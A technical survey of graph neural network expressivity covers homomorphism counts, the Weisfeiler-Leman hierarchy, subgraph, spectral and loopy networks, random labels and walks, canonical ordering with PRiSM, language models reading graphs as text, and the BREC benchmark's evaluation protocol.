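| FloydNet on k-tuples | At most (k+1)-WL | nᵏ⁺¹ | nᵏ, plus working space | For k = 3, CFI pair over the complete graph on 5 vertices |

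## Comparing models by the patterns they can count

Subgraph networks with one mark, message passing with triangle counts and transformers with random-walk encodings all separate more graphs than 1-WL and no more than 3-WL. The hierarchy has no level between those two, so it cannot rank these models. A proof that a model is "strictly stronger than 1-WL" often relies on a single pair of small graphs, which gives little idea of whether the model can count, for example, the six-membered rings in a molecule. In *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2024), Zhang, Gai and colleagues proposed describing each model by the set of patterns it can count.

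### Two ways to count a pattern

A pattern is a small graph F that we look for in a larger graph G. The subgraph count, sub(F, G), is the number of copies of F in G. The homomorphism count, hom(F, G), is the number of homomorphisms from F to G, which may merge non-adjacent vertices of F.

| Pattern | Copies, six-cycle / two triangles | Homomorphisms, six-cycle / two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 6 / 6 | 12 / 12 |
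| Path on three vertices | 6 / 6 | 24 / 24 |
| Path on four vertices | 6 / 0 | 48 / 48 |
| Triangle | 0 / 2 | 0 / 12 |
| Square | 0 / 0 | 36 / 36 |
| Six-cycle | 1 / 0 | 132 / 132 |

The corners of a triangle are all adjacent, so a homomorphism cannot merge them. Each copy of the triangle therefore accounts for six homomorphisms, one for each way of matching the corners. The square has 36 homomorphisms into each graph, although neither contains a square, because a homomorphism from a square is a closed walk of four steps, which can retrace its edges.

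To get from one count to the other, we correct for the maps that merge vertices. In a square, only opposite corners can merge. Merging one pair leaves a path on three vertices, and merging both leaves an edge. This gives

sub(square, G) = ( hom(square, G) − 2 hom(path on three vertices, G) + hom(edge, G) ) / 8

For the six-cycle, this is (36 − 48 + 12)/8 = 0. Every pattern has a formula of this kind, with one term for each graph that merging can produce from the pattern, including the pattern itself. These graphs are called the pattern's homomorphic images, and all of their coefficients are nonzero.

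### What the counts determine

László Lovász proved in 1967 that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when every pattern has the same number of homomorphisms into each. The conversion formula gives a short proof. If all the homomorphism counts of G and H agree, so do all their subgraph counts. G contains a copy of itself, so H must contain a copy of G, and likewise G must contain a copy of H. Two finite graphs that contain copies of each other are isomorphic.

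Computing homomorphism counts for arbitrary patterns is NP-hard, so the theorem does not provide a fast isomorphism test. Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, asked what the counts still determine when the patterns come from a simpler class. Counts from cycles determine the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix and nothing more. Counts from paths are numbers of walks. They agree for two graphs exactly when the equation DA = BD from fractional isomorphism has a solution whose rows and columns sum to 1, with negative entries allowed.

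Two graphs have the same number of homomorphisms from every tree exactly when colour refinement fails to separate them. To see why the counts agree when colour refinement fails, suppose the root of a tree maps to a vertex v of G. Each child of the root can then map to any neighbour of v, each grandchild to any neighbour of its parent's image, and so on. The choices are the same in the unfolding tree of v, so the number of maps depends only on v's colour. As an example of counts that differ, colour refinement separates 2-methylpentane from 3-methylpentane, and the path on four vertices has 36 homomorphisms into the first and 38 into the second.

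As a result, a computer can check in about (n + m) log n steps whether two graphs agree on infinitely many tree counts. Dell and colleagues point out that this is faster than computing the count for a single tree given as part of the input, for which the best known algorithms take quadratic time.

At higher levels, two graphs have equal homomorphism counts from all patterns of treewidth at most k exactly when k-FWL fails to separate them. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) credits this theorem to Zdeněk Dvořák and, independently, to Dell, Grohe and Rattan. Both papers call the test k-WL, following the theorists' numbering. For example, every pattern of treewidth at most 2 has equal counts in the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, but the complete graph on four vertices, which has treewidth 3, has 192 homomorphisms into the rook's graph and none into the Shrikhande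 graph.

### A set of patterns for each model

Zhang and colleagues define the homomorphism expressivity of a model as a set of patterns that meets two conditions:

- The model gives two graphs the same output, whatever its weights, exactly when every pattern in the set has equal homomorphism counts in both.
- The set is as large as possible. For every pattern outside it, there are two graphs that the model cannot separate although their counts of that pattern differ.

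Comparing two models then means comparing their sets. If model A's set contains all of model B's patterns and at least one more, A is strictly stronger. If each set has a pattern that the other lacks, each model separates some pair of graphs that the other misses. Both conclusions depend on the second condition, because without it B might be able to count a pattern that appears only in A's set.

For message passing, the set consists of all forests. For a subgraph network with one mark, Zhang and colleagues proved that a connected pattern belongs to the set exactly when deleting some vertex w from it leaves a forest. To count such a pattern, the network can treat the marked vertex as the image of w. Message passing can then count the ways to map the remaining forest into the graph so that w's neighbors go to neighbors of the marked vertex. Summing these counts over all the marked copies gives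 the total.

Deleting a vertex from a triangle leaves an edge, so the subgraph network can count triangles, which message passing cannot. The subgraph network cannot count two triangles joined by an edge, because deleting any one vertex leaves at least one triangle. This pattern has treewidth 2, so 3-WL can count it. 3-WL also separates the CFI pair built over this pattern, two graphs with 16 vertices each, but the subgraph network does not.

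Other networks with similar computational requirements can count more patterns. The Local 2-GNN also stores a vector for each pair of vertices, but updates it by moving either vertex to a neighbour, whereas the subgraph network moves only the unmarked one. It can count the joined triangles and everything the subgraph network can count. A variant called Local 2-FGNN, which keeps track of which vectors came from the same neighbour, can count a larger set of patterns, though still a smaller set than 3-WL can.

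With k marks, a network can count the connected patterns that become forests after deleting at most k vertices. A network with two marks can therefore count the complete graph on four vertices, which 3-WL cannot, but it cannot count three triangles joined in a row, which 3-WL can. The two are therefore incomparable.

Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) count triangles without marks in *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives*. A message-passing network with suitable weights can multiply the vector of vertex inputs by the adjacency matrix A three times. If every input is 1, every vertex of both the six-cycle and the two triangles ends up with 8. But the derivative of a vertex's output with respect to its own input is the matching diagonal entry of A³, which is 0 in the six-cycle and 2 in the triangles. Adding these derivatives and dividing by six gives the number of triangles. The method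 resembles marking because a mark changes one vertex's input, and a derivative measures the effect of a very small change to that input.

### Counting rings

Chemists usually want to know how many rings a molecule has, which is a subgraph count. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model determines the subgraph count of a pattern exactly when the model's set contains all the pattern's homomorphic images. A path on four vertices is a tree, but merging its two ends produces a triangle, so message passing cannot count its copies. The six-cycle contains six such paths, and the two triangles contain none. Message passing can count paths on up to three vertices, but it cannot count cycles of any length.

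3-WL can count cycles with up to seven vertices. The limit comes from the complete graph on four vertices, the smallest graph of treewidth 3, which is a homomorphic image of the eight-cycle but not of any shorter cycle. A homomorphic image of a cycle is the graph covered by a closed walk of the same length. Such a walk uses an even number of edge ends at each vertex, counting repeats, but every vertex of this complete graph has three edges. A walk that covers all six edges must therefore repeat at least two of them, so it takes at least eight steps.

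Martin Fürer showed the failure at length eight in *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm* (2017), using a CFI pair built from a tetrahedron, and left the case of seven open. Vikraman Arvind and colleagues settled that case in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018). The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph also show the failure at length eight. Among the images of the eight-cycle, only the complete graph on four vertices has different counts in the two graphs, and the conversion formula then gives the rook's graph 264 more eight-cycles. Arvind and colleagues also showed that no fixed level of the hierarchy can count paths of every length, for the similar reason that every complete graph is an image of some long enough path.

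A subgraph network with one mark can also count cycles of up to seven vertices in a whole graph, so it matches 3-WL on this measure with much less computation. It does worse at counting the rings that contain a particular atom. The network's vector for an atom comes from the copy in which that atom is marked, so deleting the marked vertex alone must turn the pattern into a forest, even after we merge non-adjacent vertices. A five-cycle through the marked vertex w fails this test, because merging the two neighbours of w produces a triangle with w hanging from one corner, and deleting w leaves the triangle. The network can therefore count cycles through a given vertex only up to length four. The Local 2-GNN can count them up to length seven, so it is the better choice for predictions about single atoms.

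### Spectral networks

*Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Gai, Du and colleagues, 2025) proved that a network given all the eigenvalue projections, or equivalently all the walk counts, can count exactly the patterns called "parallel trees". A parallel tree is made from a tree by replacing each edge with one or more separate paths between the same two ends. For example, replacing the edge of a single-edge tree with three paths, one of length one and two of length five, gives the carbon skeleton of decalin.

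Bundles appear because the network can multiply walk counts. If 3 walks of length two and 5 walks of length four lead from u to v, there are 3 × 5 = 15 ways to map a bundle made of one path of each length. Message passing then combines the bundles into a tree, just as it combines edges into an ordinary tree.

Two triangles joined by an edge form a parallel tree, since each triangle is a bundle of an edge and a two-step path. A spectral network with two layers can therefore count this pattern, but the subgraph network cannot. The subgraph network can count a path of five vertices that are all joined to one extra vertex, because deleting the extra vertex leaves the path. That pattern is not a parallel tree, so no spectral network of any depth can count it. 3-WL can count it, so spectral networks are strictly less expressive than 3-WL.

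Each layer adds one level to the depth of the trees, and Gai and colleagues proved that every additional layer lets the network separate more graphs. This disproved a conjecture that a constant number of layers is always enough. Two layers can count all the cycles that 3-WL can. One layer can count cycles of up to six vertices, but counting seven-cycles takes two because one of their images is a triangle with an edge hanging from each of two corners, which is a parallel tree of depth two.

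The eigenvalues alone are much weaker. Their set contains only the single vertex, the edge and the cycles. Because it lacks the path on three vertices, the eigenvalues do not determine the number of squares, although they do determine the number of triangles.

### The loopy hierarchy

Counting longer rings with higher levels of the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Paolino, Maskey and colleagues proposed a different series of tests in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Loopy*. In the r-loopy test, a vertex v collects the colours of its neighbours and the sequence of colours along every path of up to r edges that joins two different neighbours of v without passing through v. When r = 0, the test is the same as colour refinement.

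Any such path forms a cycle with v, so the r-loopy test can count cycles of up to r + 2 vertices. With r = 1, it distinguishes the six-cycle from the two triangles in one round, because a vertex's two neighbours are adjacent only in the triangles. With r = 3, it detects the five-membered rings that distinguish bicyclopentyl from decalin.

The loopy tests and the k-WL tests cannot be ranked in a single order of strength. For every k, some r lets the loopy test separate graphs that k-WL cannot. For k = 3, r = 6 is enough, because the loopy test can then count eight-cycles and 3-WL cannot. But the loopy test with r = 6 cannot tell a cycle of 20 vertices from two cycles of ten, because its paths are too short to close either kind of cycle. 3-WL can tell them apart by the distances between vertices.

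Paolino and colleagues report that their networks also separated the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph when r was below 6. The rule above cannot explain this. All the vertices in both graphs start with the same colour and lie on equally many cycles of each length up to seven, so they still share one colour when r is 5 or less. Either the networks used information that the rule leaves out, or the differences came from numerical error.

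The r-loopy test can count homomorphisms from every cactus graph whose cycles have at most r + 2 vertices. In a cactus, each edge lies on at most one cycle. The skeleton of bicyclopentyl is a cactus, but that of decalin is not, because its two rings share a bond. The two joined triangles are also a cactus, so even the 1-loopy test separates some graphs that a subgraph network cannot. Cacti are only some of the patterns the test can count, and Paolino and colleagues leave the full set as an open question. We can therefore use their theorem to show that another model cannot count a pattern the loopy test counts, but not to find patterns the loopy test cannot count.

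The amount of computation depends on the number of paths. In a graph with n vertices and d neighbours per vertex, it grows like n times dʳ, which rules out dense graphs. Molecules have few short cycles, so they have few such paths. ZINC12K, a dataset of 12,000 molecules, has 598,000 edges but only 374,000 paths for r up to 5. Training took about 10 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 329 seconds for a network based on 3-WL.

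### Learning to count

All these theorems are about what a model's output determines, so a model that can count a pattern in this sense may still not learn to output the right number.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks to output cycle counts. They gave the networks similar sizes and training budgets. Gai and colleagues later added a spectral network, and Yu and colleagues added FloydNet, the network with attention over pairs. The table gives the normalised mean absolute error on new graphs. The last two columns are for cycles through a given vertex.

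| Network | 3-cycles | 4-cycles | 5-cycles | 6-cycles | 5-cycles at a vertex | 6-cycles at a vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 0.358 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.146 | 0.300 | 0.207 |
| Spectral | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.089 | – | – |
| Subgraph, one mark | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| Local 2-GNN | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Local 2-FGNN | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
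| FloydNet | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The theory predicts some of these results well. The subgraph network can count five-cycles in a whole graph but not at a single vertex, and its error rises from 0.024 on the first task to 0.092 on the second. The Local 2-GNN can do both, and its error shows no similar increase.

However, the size of a model's error does not show whether the model can count a pattern in principle. The spectral network can count six-cycles in principle, but its error was 0.089, slightly higher than the 0.082 of the subgraph network, which cannot count them at a vertex. Yu and colleagues have proved only an upper limit on what FloydNet can separate, so it is not guaranteed to count any of these patterns, yet it made the smallest errors in the table.

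Gai and colleagues also trained networks to output homomorphism counts for five patterns. The spectral network had errors of 0.045 and 0.046 on the two patterns in its set. Its errors were almost as low on two of the three patterns outside the set, at 0.053 and 0.048, but much higher on the third, at 0.303. The low errors outside the set are likely possible because a theorem about a missing pattern guarantees only that the model fails on at least one pair of graphs, and such pairs may be rare in a dataset. On other graphs, the model can estimate the count from patterns it does capture.

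Paolino and colleagues reached errors of 0.0005 or less when counting cycles of three to six vertices, but they set r to match each cycle length. The number of paths a vertex collects is then nearly the cycle count, so the network has little left to learn.

A larger set of patterns can make learning harder. In *Graph Representational Learning* (2025), message passing with added cycle counts generalised best on an artificial cycle-counting task, while more expressive models tended to overfit, doing well on the training graphs but worse on new ones.

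## Models that the hierarchy does not bound

The upper limits proved so far assume that the network starts from vectors that do not depend on how the vertices are numbered, and that every step treats all vertices alike. For any fixed level of the hierarchy, a model that breaks either assumption can separate graphs that the level cannot. Requiring an invariant final output does not impose a limit by itself, since an exact isomorphism test is also invariant.

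### Giving every vertex its own label

If every vertex of an unlabelled graph starts with a different number, message passing can detect triangles in two layers. In the first layer, each vertex collects its neighbours' numbers into a list. In the second, it collects its neighbours' lists and compares them with its own. If a number appears both in its own list and in a neighbour's list, the vertex lies on a triangle.

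In a triangle numbered 1, 2, 3, vertex 1 has the neighbor list {2, 3} and receives {1, 3} from vertex 2, so 3 appears in both lists. In a six-cycle numbered in order, vertex 1 has {2, 6} and receives {1, 3} from vertex 2 and {1, 5} from vertex 6, neither of which shares a number with its own list. Any distinct numbers give the same result, because the network only checks whether two numbers are equal.

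*On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-layer construction and leaves open whether two layers can exceed colour refinement. The argument above shows that two layers can, provided they may use any functions.

When every vertex has a distinct number as its label, one layer gives the readout enough information to compute any function of the graph, not just to detect triangles. After that layer, each vertex holds its own number and those of its neighbours, and these lists together contain every edge.

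Graphs rarely come with such labels, so a common method is to draw them at random. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* that this makes message passing universal in the following sense. For any invariant function f on graphs with at most n vertices, and any positive ε and δ, there is a message-passing network with random starting values that, for each such graph G, gives an output within ε of f(G) with probability at least 1 − δ.

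The proof uses the counting logic C₂. Once every vertex has its own label, a C₂ sentence can specify for each pair of labels whether their vertices are adjacent, which describes the graph completely. The random values only have to be distinct. A graph with 20 vertices has 190 pairs, so if each vertex gets one of 19,000 equally likely values, the chance that any two vertices share a value is at most 1%.

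The theorem does not limit the size of the network, which may be enormous because f can be very hard to compute.

### What random labels cost

With random labels, two runs on the same graph can give different outputs. Isomorphic graphs still have the same distribution of outputs, so the average over all possible labels is an invariant function. Theorists therefore call these models invariant in expectation.

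An average over runs can separate graphs when a single run does not, as with a triangle and a six-cycle. Each vertex starts with 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. Let p(v) be the sum of the neighbours' starting values, and q(v) the sum of the neighbours' p. The average of p(v)·q(v) over all coin tosses is the number of closed walks of length three from v, which is 2 in the triangle and 0 in the six-cycle. In one run, however, the product for a vertex of the triangle is 8 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, while for a vertex of the six-cycle it ranges from −8 to 8. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.35, which is usually enough to tell 2 from 0.

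The network also has to learn which differences between labels to ignore. Abboud and colleagues tested this on EXP, a set of 600 pairs of planar graphs that encode logical formulas. Only one formula in each pair can be true. 2-FWL separates every pair, but colour refinement separates none, so an ordinary message-passing network must score 50%. With random starting values, it reached 96.6% to 98.0%, close to the 99.7% of a network on triples, but it learned more slowly and needed careful tuning. Randomising only part of each starting vector helped.

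A network can also learn to ignore the labels entirely. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a vertex lies on a triangle, using graphs with 100 vertices. They tested them on similar graphs and on denser ones:

| Training method | Accuracy, similar graphs | Accuracy, denser graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting value everywhere | 75.4% | 53.7% |
| New random labels in every run | 74.9% | 57.0% |
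| Random labels with a penalty for varying outputs | 88.5% | 78.2% |

With plain random labels, changing a vertex's label almost never changed the prediction, but the network did little better than one without labels. SIRI, the method in the last row, runs the network twice with different labels and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of final vectors to the training loss. A network could also keep this penalty low by ignoring the labels, so the theory does not guarantee that SIRI will use them. In practice SIRI did use them, and it learned faster on EXP and separated more pairs in the BREC test set than plain random labels did.

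SIRI applies the penalty only to the last layer because the early layers must depend on the labels, even if the final answer does not. If every layer's output were independent of the labels, replacing all the labels with the number 1 would change nothing, and the result would be an ordinary message-passing network. A network that is invariant on its training graphs can still vary on new ones, so testing for variation requires new graphs.

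Random labels remove the Weisfeiler-Leman limit, but they do not make graph isomorphism easier. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues point out that a network whose output never depended on the labels, and that could compute every invariant function, would still have to solve graph isomorphism.

### Recording walks and searches

A random walk repeatedly moves from a vertex to a randomly chosen neighbour. In *Revisiting Random Walks for Learning on Graphs*, Kim, Zaghen and colleagues (2024) number the vertices in the order the walk first reaches them, so the walk a, b, c, a becomes 1-2-3-1. The record 1-2-3-1 shows that the graph contains a triangle. A three-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/4 in a triangle and never in a six-cycle.

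The records do not depend on the original numbering, so isomorphic graphs produce each record with the same probability. The network that processes the records therefore gives the same average prediction for isomorphic graphs, even if it has no built-in invariance.

Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025) proved in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* that if the records contain only the vertices' labels and the visits are not numbered, even a complete collection of long walks separates no more graphs than message passing. On an unlabelled graph, for example, every three-step walk would give the same label four times.

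Kim and colleagues also use a richer record that lists, at each new vertex, any earlier vertices adjacent to it besides the one the walk just left. A walk through four mutually adjacent vertices (a 4-clique) gives 1-2-3⟨1⟩-4⟨1, 2⟩. This record can occur in the rook's graph but never in the Shrikhande graph, which has no 4-clique. Kim and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa to read walk records as text, and it achieved perfect accuracy in identifying strongly regular graphs that 3-WL cannot separate.

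Once a walk has visited every vertex, the richer record contains every edge, and a sufficiently powerful reader can approximate any invariant function from it. If a walk takes C steps on average to visit all vertices, C/δ steps are enough to visit them all with probability at least 1 − δ. On a graph with n vertices, C can grow like n³ when the walk picks neighbours with equal probability. Kim and colleagues reduce this to n² by weighting each edge by one divided by the smaller of its two ends' neighbour counts. For a molecule with 30 atoms, 95% certainty would still take 18,000 steps, ignoring constants.

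In October 2025 Ito and colleagues replaced walks with random depth-first searches. A search moves to a random unvisited neighbour for as long as it can, then backs up to the most recent vertex that still has an unvisited neighbour. The search reaches all n vertices of a connected graph and follows n − 1 edges, which form a tree. It may miss some edges on cycles, so the network combines several searches.

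If no vertex has more than d neighbours, a search follows any given edge with probability at least 1/d, because it has at most d neighbours to choose from when it first reaches one end of the edge. After s searches, the chance that the edge is still missing is at most (1 − 1/d)ˢ. For a molecule with 30 atoms, 33 bonds and at most four neighbours per atom, 29 searches capture every bond with at least 99% probability. Most molecules need fewer, because every search follows all the bonds that lie outside rings. For fixed d, the required number of searches grows only like log n.

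This coverage matters most when the network sees few sequences. On ClinTox, a drug toxicity dataset, Ito and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a positive example above a negative one. With one sequence per molecule, the search network scored 88.1% and the best walk network 71.0%. With 16 sequences, they scored 88.5% and 89.1%. The searches therefore save computation here, but their advantage in accuracy disappears with more sequences. They suit dense graphs less well, because covering all the edges takes many more searches.

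### Sorting the vertices first

A program can compute vertex labels by a fixed rule instead of drawing them at random. A canonical ordering arranges the vertices so that isomorphic graphs become identical. The network that receives the ordered graph may treat the first vertex differently from the second, but the whole model is still invariant and deterministic. The hierarchy does not bound such a model because the program can use any algorithm to compute the ordering, including ones that no fixed level of k-FWL can simulate.

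A fast canonical ordering for all graphs would solve the isomorphism problem, so provable methods cover special classes. In May 2026, Hordan and colleagues proved that no fixed level of the hierarchy separates all graphs with a simple spectrum. They also gave a complete method for these graphs, called PRiSM (Partition, Refine, Solve, Match). It starts from a table with one row per vertex and one column per eigenvector. The row order and the sign of each column are arbitrary.

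Their example has four vertices, here named A to D. The numbers are only illustrative, since the columns of a real table would be perpendicular:

| Vertex | Original row | After flipping all four columns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 1 | −1, −1, −2, −1 |
| B | −1, 0, −1, −2 | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| C | −1, −1, −2, −1 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| D | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, −1, −2 |

1. **Partition.** The program groups vertices whose rows agree when it ignores signs. A and C form one group, and B and D the other.
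2. **Refine.** It runs a form of colour refinement on products of entries from the same column, which stay the same when that column changes sign. This splits neither group here.
3. **Solve.** It decides which columns to flip. In the example, each group must contain a row without negative entries, and only flipping all four columns achieves this. In general, the program turns the conditions on the signs into equations in 0 and 1 and picks a solution by a fixed rule.
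4. **Match.** It sorts the rows. With larger numbers first, the order is C, B, D, A.

The third step takes PRiSM outside the hierarchy, because k-FWL cannot solve systems of equations in 0 and 1 on CFI graphs. Earlier methods chose the sign of each column separately, so they could not choose one when reordering the column's entries could turn it into its own negative, as with (1, 0, −1). PRiSM uses all the columns together to choose the signs.

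The sorting often takes little computation. In the molecular datasets that Hordan and colleagues checked, the absolute values alone gave every vertex a different row in 14% to 45% of the graphs. The guarantee does not cover graphs with repeated eigenvalues, such as the six-cycle and the two triangles. PRiSM uses a heuristic for these graphs.

Canonical orderings also change abruptly in response to small changes in the input. If the entries that determine the order of two vertices are 0.500 and 0.501, a slight change in one edge weight can reverse their order and swap two rows. If the entry that determines a column's sign passes through zero, the whole column changes sign.

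A small change to a graph can change its eigenvectors sharply when two eigenvalues are close. For example, if two vertices have the label 1 and are joined by an edge of tiny weight ε, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to length. If we remove the edge and raise the first label to 1 + ε, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), however small ε is. The universality theorem for PRiSM therefore requires a minimum gap between eigenvalues. Hordan and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering is discontinuous and think this is probably unavoidable. A network that uses this ordering may have to learn that two very different tables describe nearly the same graph.

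### Language models that read graphs as text

A language model can read a square as the text "0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3". The vertex names act as unique labels, so the Weisfeiler-Leman limits do not apply. Using a transformer does not by itself remove these limits, since the transformer of Ma and colleagues is still limited by its invariant encodings.

Language models normally lack this invariance. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) attributes this to the encodings of each token's position in the text and to the causal mask, which prevents a token from using information from later tokens. It cites work by Béni Egressy and Jan Stühmer, who had to replace both to guarantee that order does not matter.

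Renumbering the vertices is a good test for such models. The answer to a question about the whole graph cannot depend on the numbering, so if a model's answer changes, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct one. The test also reveals shortcuts. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) found one in a benchmark task about bipartite graphs, whose vertices form two sets with edges only between them. The benchmark always gave the lower numbers to one set, and a model fine-tuned on this data did worse once the numbers were shuffled.

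Herbst and colleagues tested six models on 49 graph tasks, with ten random renumberings of each graph. They turned off random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the change in the text. Larger general-purpose models gave more consistent answers. Fine-tuning smaller models on graph tasks made their numerical answers vary less, but mainly because more of them were correct.

Consistency is not enough, since a model that always answers "not isomorphic" never changes its answer. A sound experiment on isomorphism must therefore include both kinds of pairs and report them separately. Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, did this with 400 non-isomorphic pairs and 400 pairs made of a graph and a renumbered copy. They wrote each graph in three text formats and used both a short prompt and one that explained isomorphism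 and stated that vertex names are arbitrary. The ranges cover the three formats:

| Model | Non-isomorphic pairs correct, both prompts | Renumbered copies recognised, short prompt | Renumbered copies recognised, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.5–100% | 0–0.5% | 11.2–18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5–100% | 2.0–11.2% | 4.5–39.2% |

The models score high on non-isomorphic pairs mostly because they tend to answer "not isomorphic". Thushalika and colleagues did not test graphs against copies with the same vertex numbering, so the experiment cannot show how much of the failure is due to renumbering. They also did not ask the models to reason step by step.

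*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) avoids the problem of a preferred answer by asking models for the renaming itself. Each model received two SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, that described the same molecule with its atoms in different random orders, and had to match the atoms without external tools. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, matched 52% of the molecules correctly, while GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, matched none. Accuracy was lower for larger molecules.

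When both strings followed standard ordering rules from different starting atoms, o3-mini's score rose to 69%. Long stretches of the two strings could then be identical, so the model could match characters without working out the molecule's structure. Neither experiment tested the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores do not show what current models can do. A model that can run code could also pass the question to an isomorphism solver.

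Random features are one way to make language models less sensitive to vertex numbering. In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) remove the list of edges from the text. A graph network computes a vector for each vertex from random starting values, averages it over several draws, and passes it through a graph transformer before adding it to the language model's layers. They report that the model is robust to renumbering. Its output is not guaranteed to stay exactly the same, however, because it averages only a limited number of draws and the language model keeps its causal mask.

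## Measuring a trained model on hard graph pairs

A trained network may separate fewer pairs of graphs than theory allows, because it has only the weights that training found and it computes with rounded numbers. The pairs it does separate make up its realised expressive power. Researchers measure this by running the network on pairs that colour refinement cannot separate and checking whether the two outputs differ.

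### Three early test sets

Wang and Zhang (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, review the three test sets that earlier papers used most and add a larger one, BREC:

| Test set | Graphs | Essentially different graphs | Vertices per graph | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | 1,200 | 6 | 33–73 | Sort the graphs into 2 classes |
| CSL | 150 | 10 | 41 | Sort the graphs into 10 classes |
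| SR25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | Sort the graphs into 15 classes |
| BREC | 800 | 800 | 10–198 | Separate the two graphs in each of 400 pairs |

Abboud and colleagues tested random labels on EXP, a set of 600 pairs of graphs. Each graph has a core that encodes a formula and a separate planar part, which is the same in both graphs of a pair and only adds noise. The pairs use just three different pairs of cores, so a network that separates those three can score close to 100%.

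CSL stands for "circulant skip links". Each graph is a ring of 41 vertices in which every vertex also has edges to the two vertices r places away. The set uses ten values of r and includes 15 renumbered copies of the graph for each value. Every vertex has four neighbours, so colour refinement separates none of these graphs, but a little extra information can tell some of them apart. Counting triangles, for example, separates the graph with r = 2, where every vertex lies on a triangle, from the graph with r = 3, where none does.

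SR25 contains 15 strongly regular graphs with parameters (25, 12, 5, 6). A network no stronger than 3-WL gives them all the same output, so it classifies only one correctly and scores 6.67%, the same as guessing. Some models that partly exceed 3-WL score 100%. The networks train and test on the same 15 graphs, so the task doesn't require them to generalise.

By 2024 most new models scored nearly 100% on EXP and CSL, and most scored 6.67% on SR25. These results show whether a model exceeds 1-WL and whether it separates some graphs that 3-WL cannot, but they do not rank the many models in between.

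### The pairs in BREC

BREC first appeared in 2023. Colour refinement fails on all 400 of its pairs, so an ordinary message-passing network scores zero. The pairs vary in difficulty, which gives models between 1-WL and 3-WL different scores:

| Category | Pairs | Pairs that 3-WL separates |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 |
| Regular: simple | 50 | 50 |
| Regular: strongly regular | 50 | 0 |
| Regular: 4-vertex condition | 20 | 0 |
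| Regular: distance-regular | 20 | 0 |
| Extension | 100 | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | 60 |

To find the basic pairs, Wang and Zhang ran colour refinement on all 11.7 million connected graphs with ten vertices. Of these, 83,074, about 0.7%, ended with the same colours as another graph. They chose the 60 basic pairs at random from this group, excluding regular graphs.

BREC goes beyond the earlier test sets by including distance-regular graphs and graphs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition. A graph satisfies the 4-vertex condition if it is strongly regular and the number of edges among the common neighbours of two vertices depends only on whether the two are adjacent. The rook's graph satisfies it, because two squares have adjacent common neighbours exactly when the squares themselves are adjacent, but the Shrikhande graph does not. In a distance-regular graph, the number of vertices at distance i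 from u and distance j from v depends only on i, j and the distance between u and v. Once 3-WL has distinguished all the distances in such a graph, it can make no further distinctions, so it cannot separate two distance-regular graphs with the same parameters.

The extension pairs fall between 1-WL and 3-WL in difficulty. Most are pairs of ten-vertex graphs that remain hard to tell apart even when each vertex starts with extra information about its surroundings. For instance, counts of all patterns with up to three vertices separate only five of the 100 pairs.

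The CFI pairs come from base graphs with three to seven vertices. 3-WL separates 60 of the pairs, another 20 require 4-WL, and 4-WL cannot separate the remaining 20.

### How the test decides

The protocol trains a separate network for each pair. The network processes both graphs with the same weights and returns a vector of 16 numbers for each. The loss is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the network cannot separate the graphs, the vectors coincide and the loss stays at 1. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' magnitudes, so the network cannot reduce the loss just by scaling up its outputs, which would magnify rounding errors.

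Rounding makes it hard to tell whether two outputs really differ. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Renumbering a graph changes the order in which the network adds numbers, so the output can shift slightly even for an invariant network. The test therefore compares the difference between two graphs with the size of these shifts:

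1. Make q = 32 randomly renumbered copies of each graph, G and H, and pair each copy of G with a copy of H.
2. Subtract the outputs within each pair, which gives 32 difference vectors of length d = 16.
3. Compute the average m of these vectors and their covariance matrix S, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. Combine them into T² = q · mᵀS⁻¹m.
4. Repeat the calculation with renumbered copies of G in place of the copies of H. This is the reliability check.
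5. Count the pair as separated only if T² is above a threshold for G and H and below it for G and its own copies.

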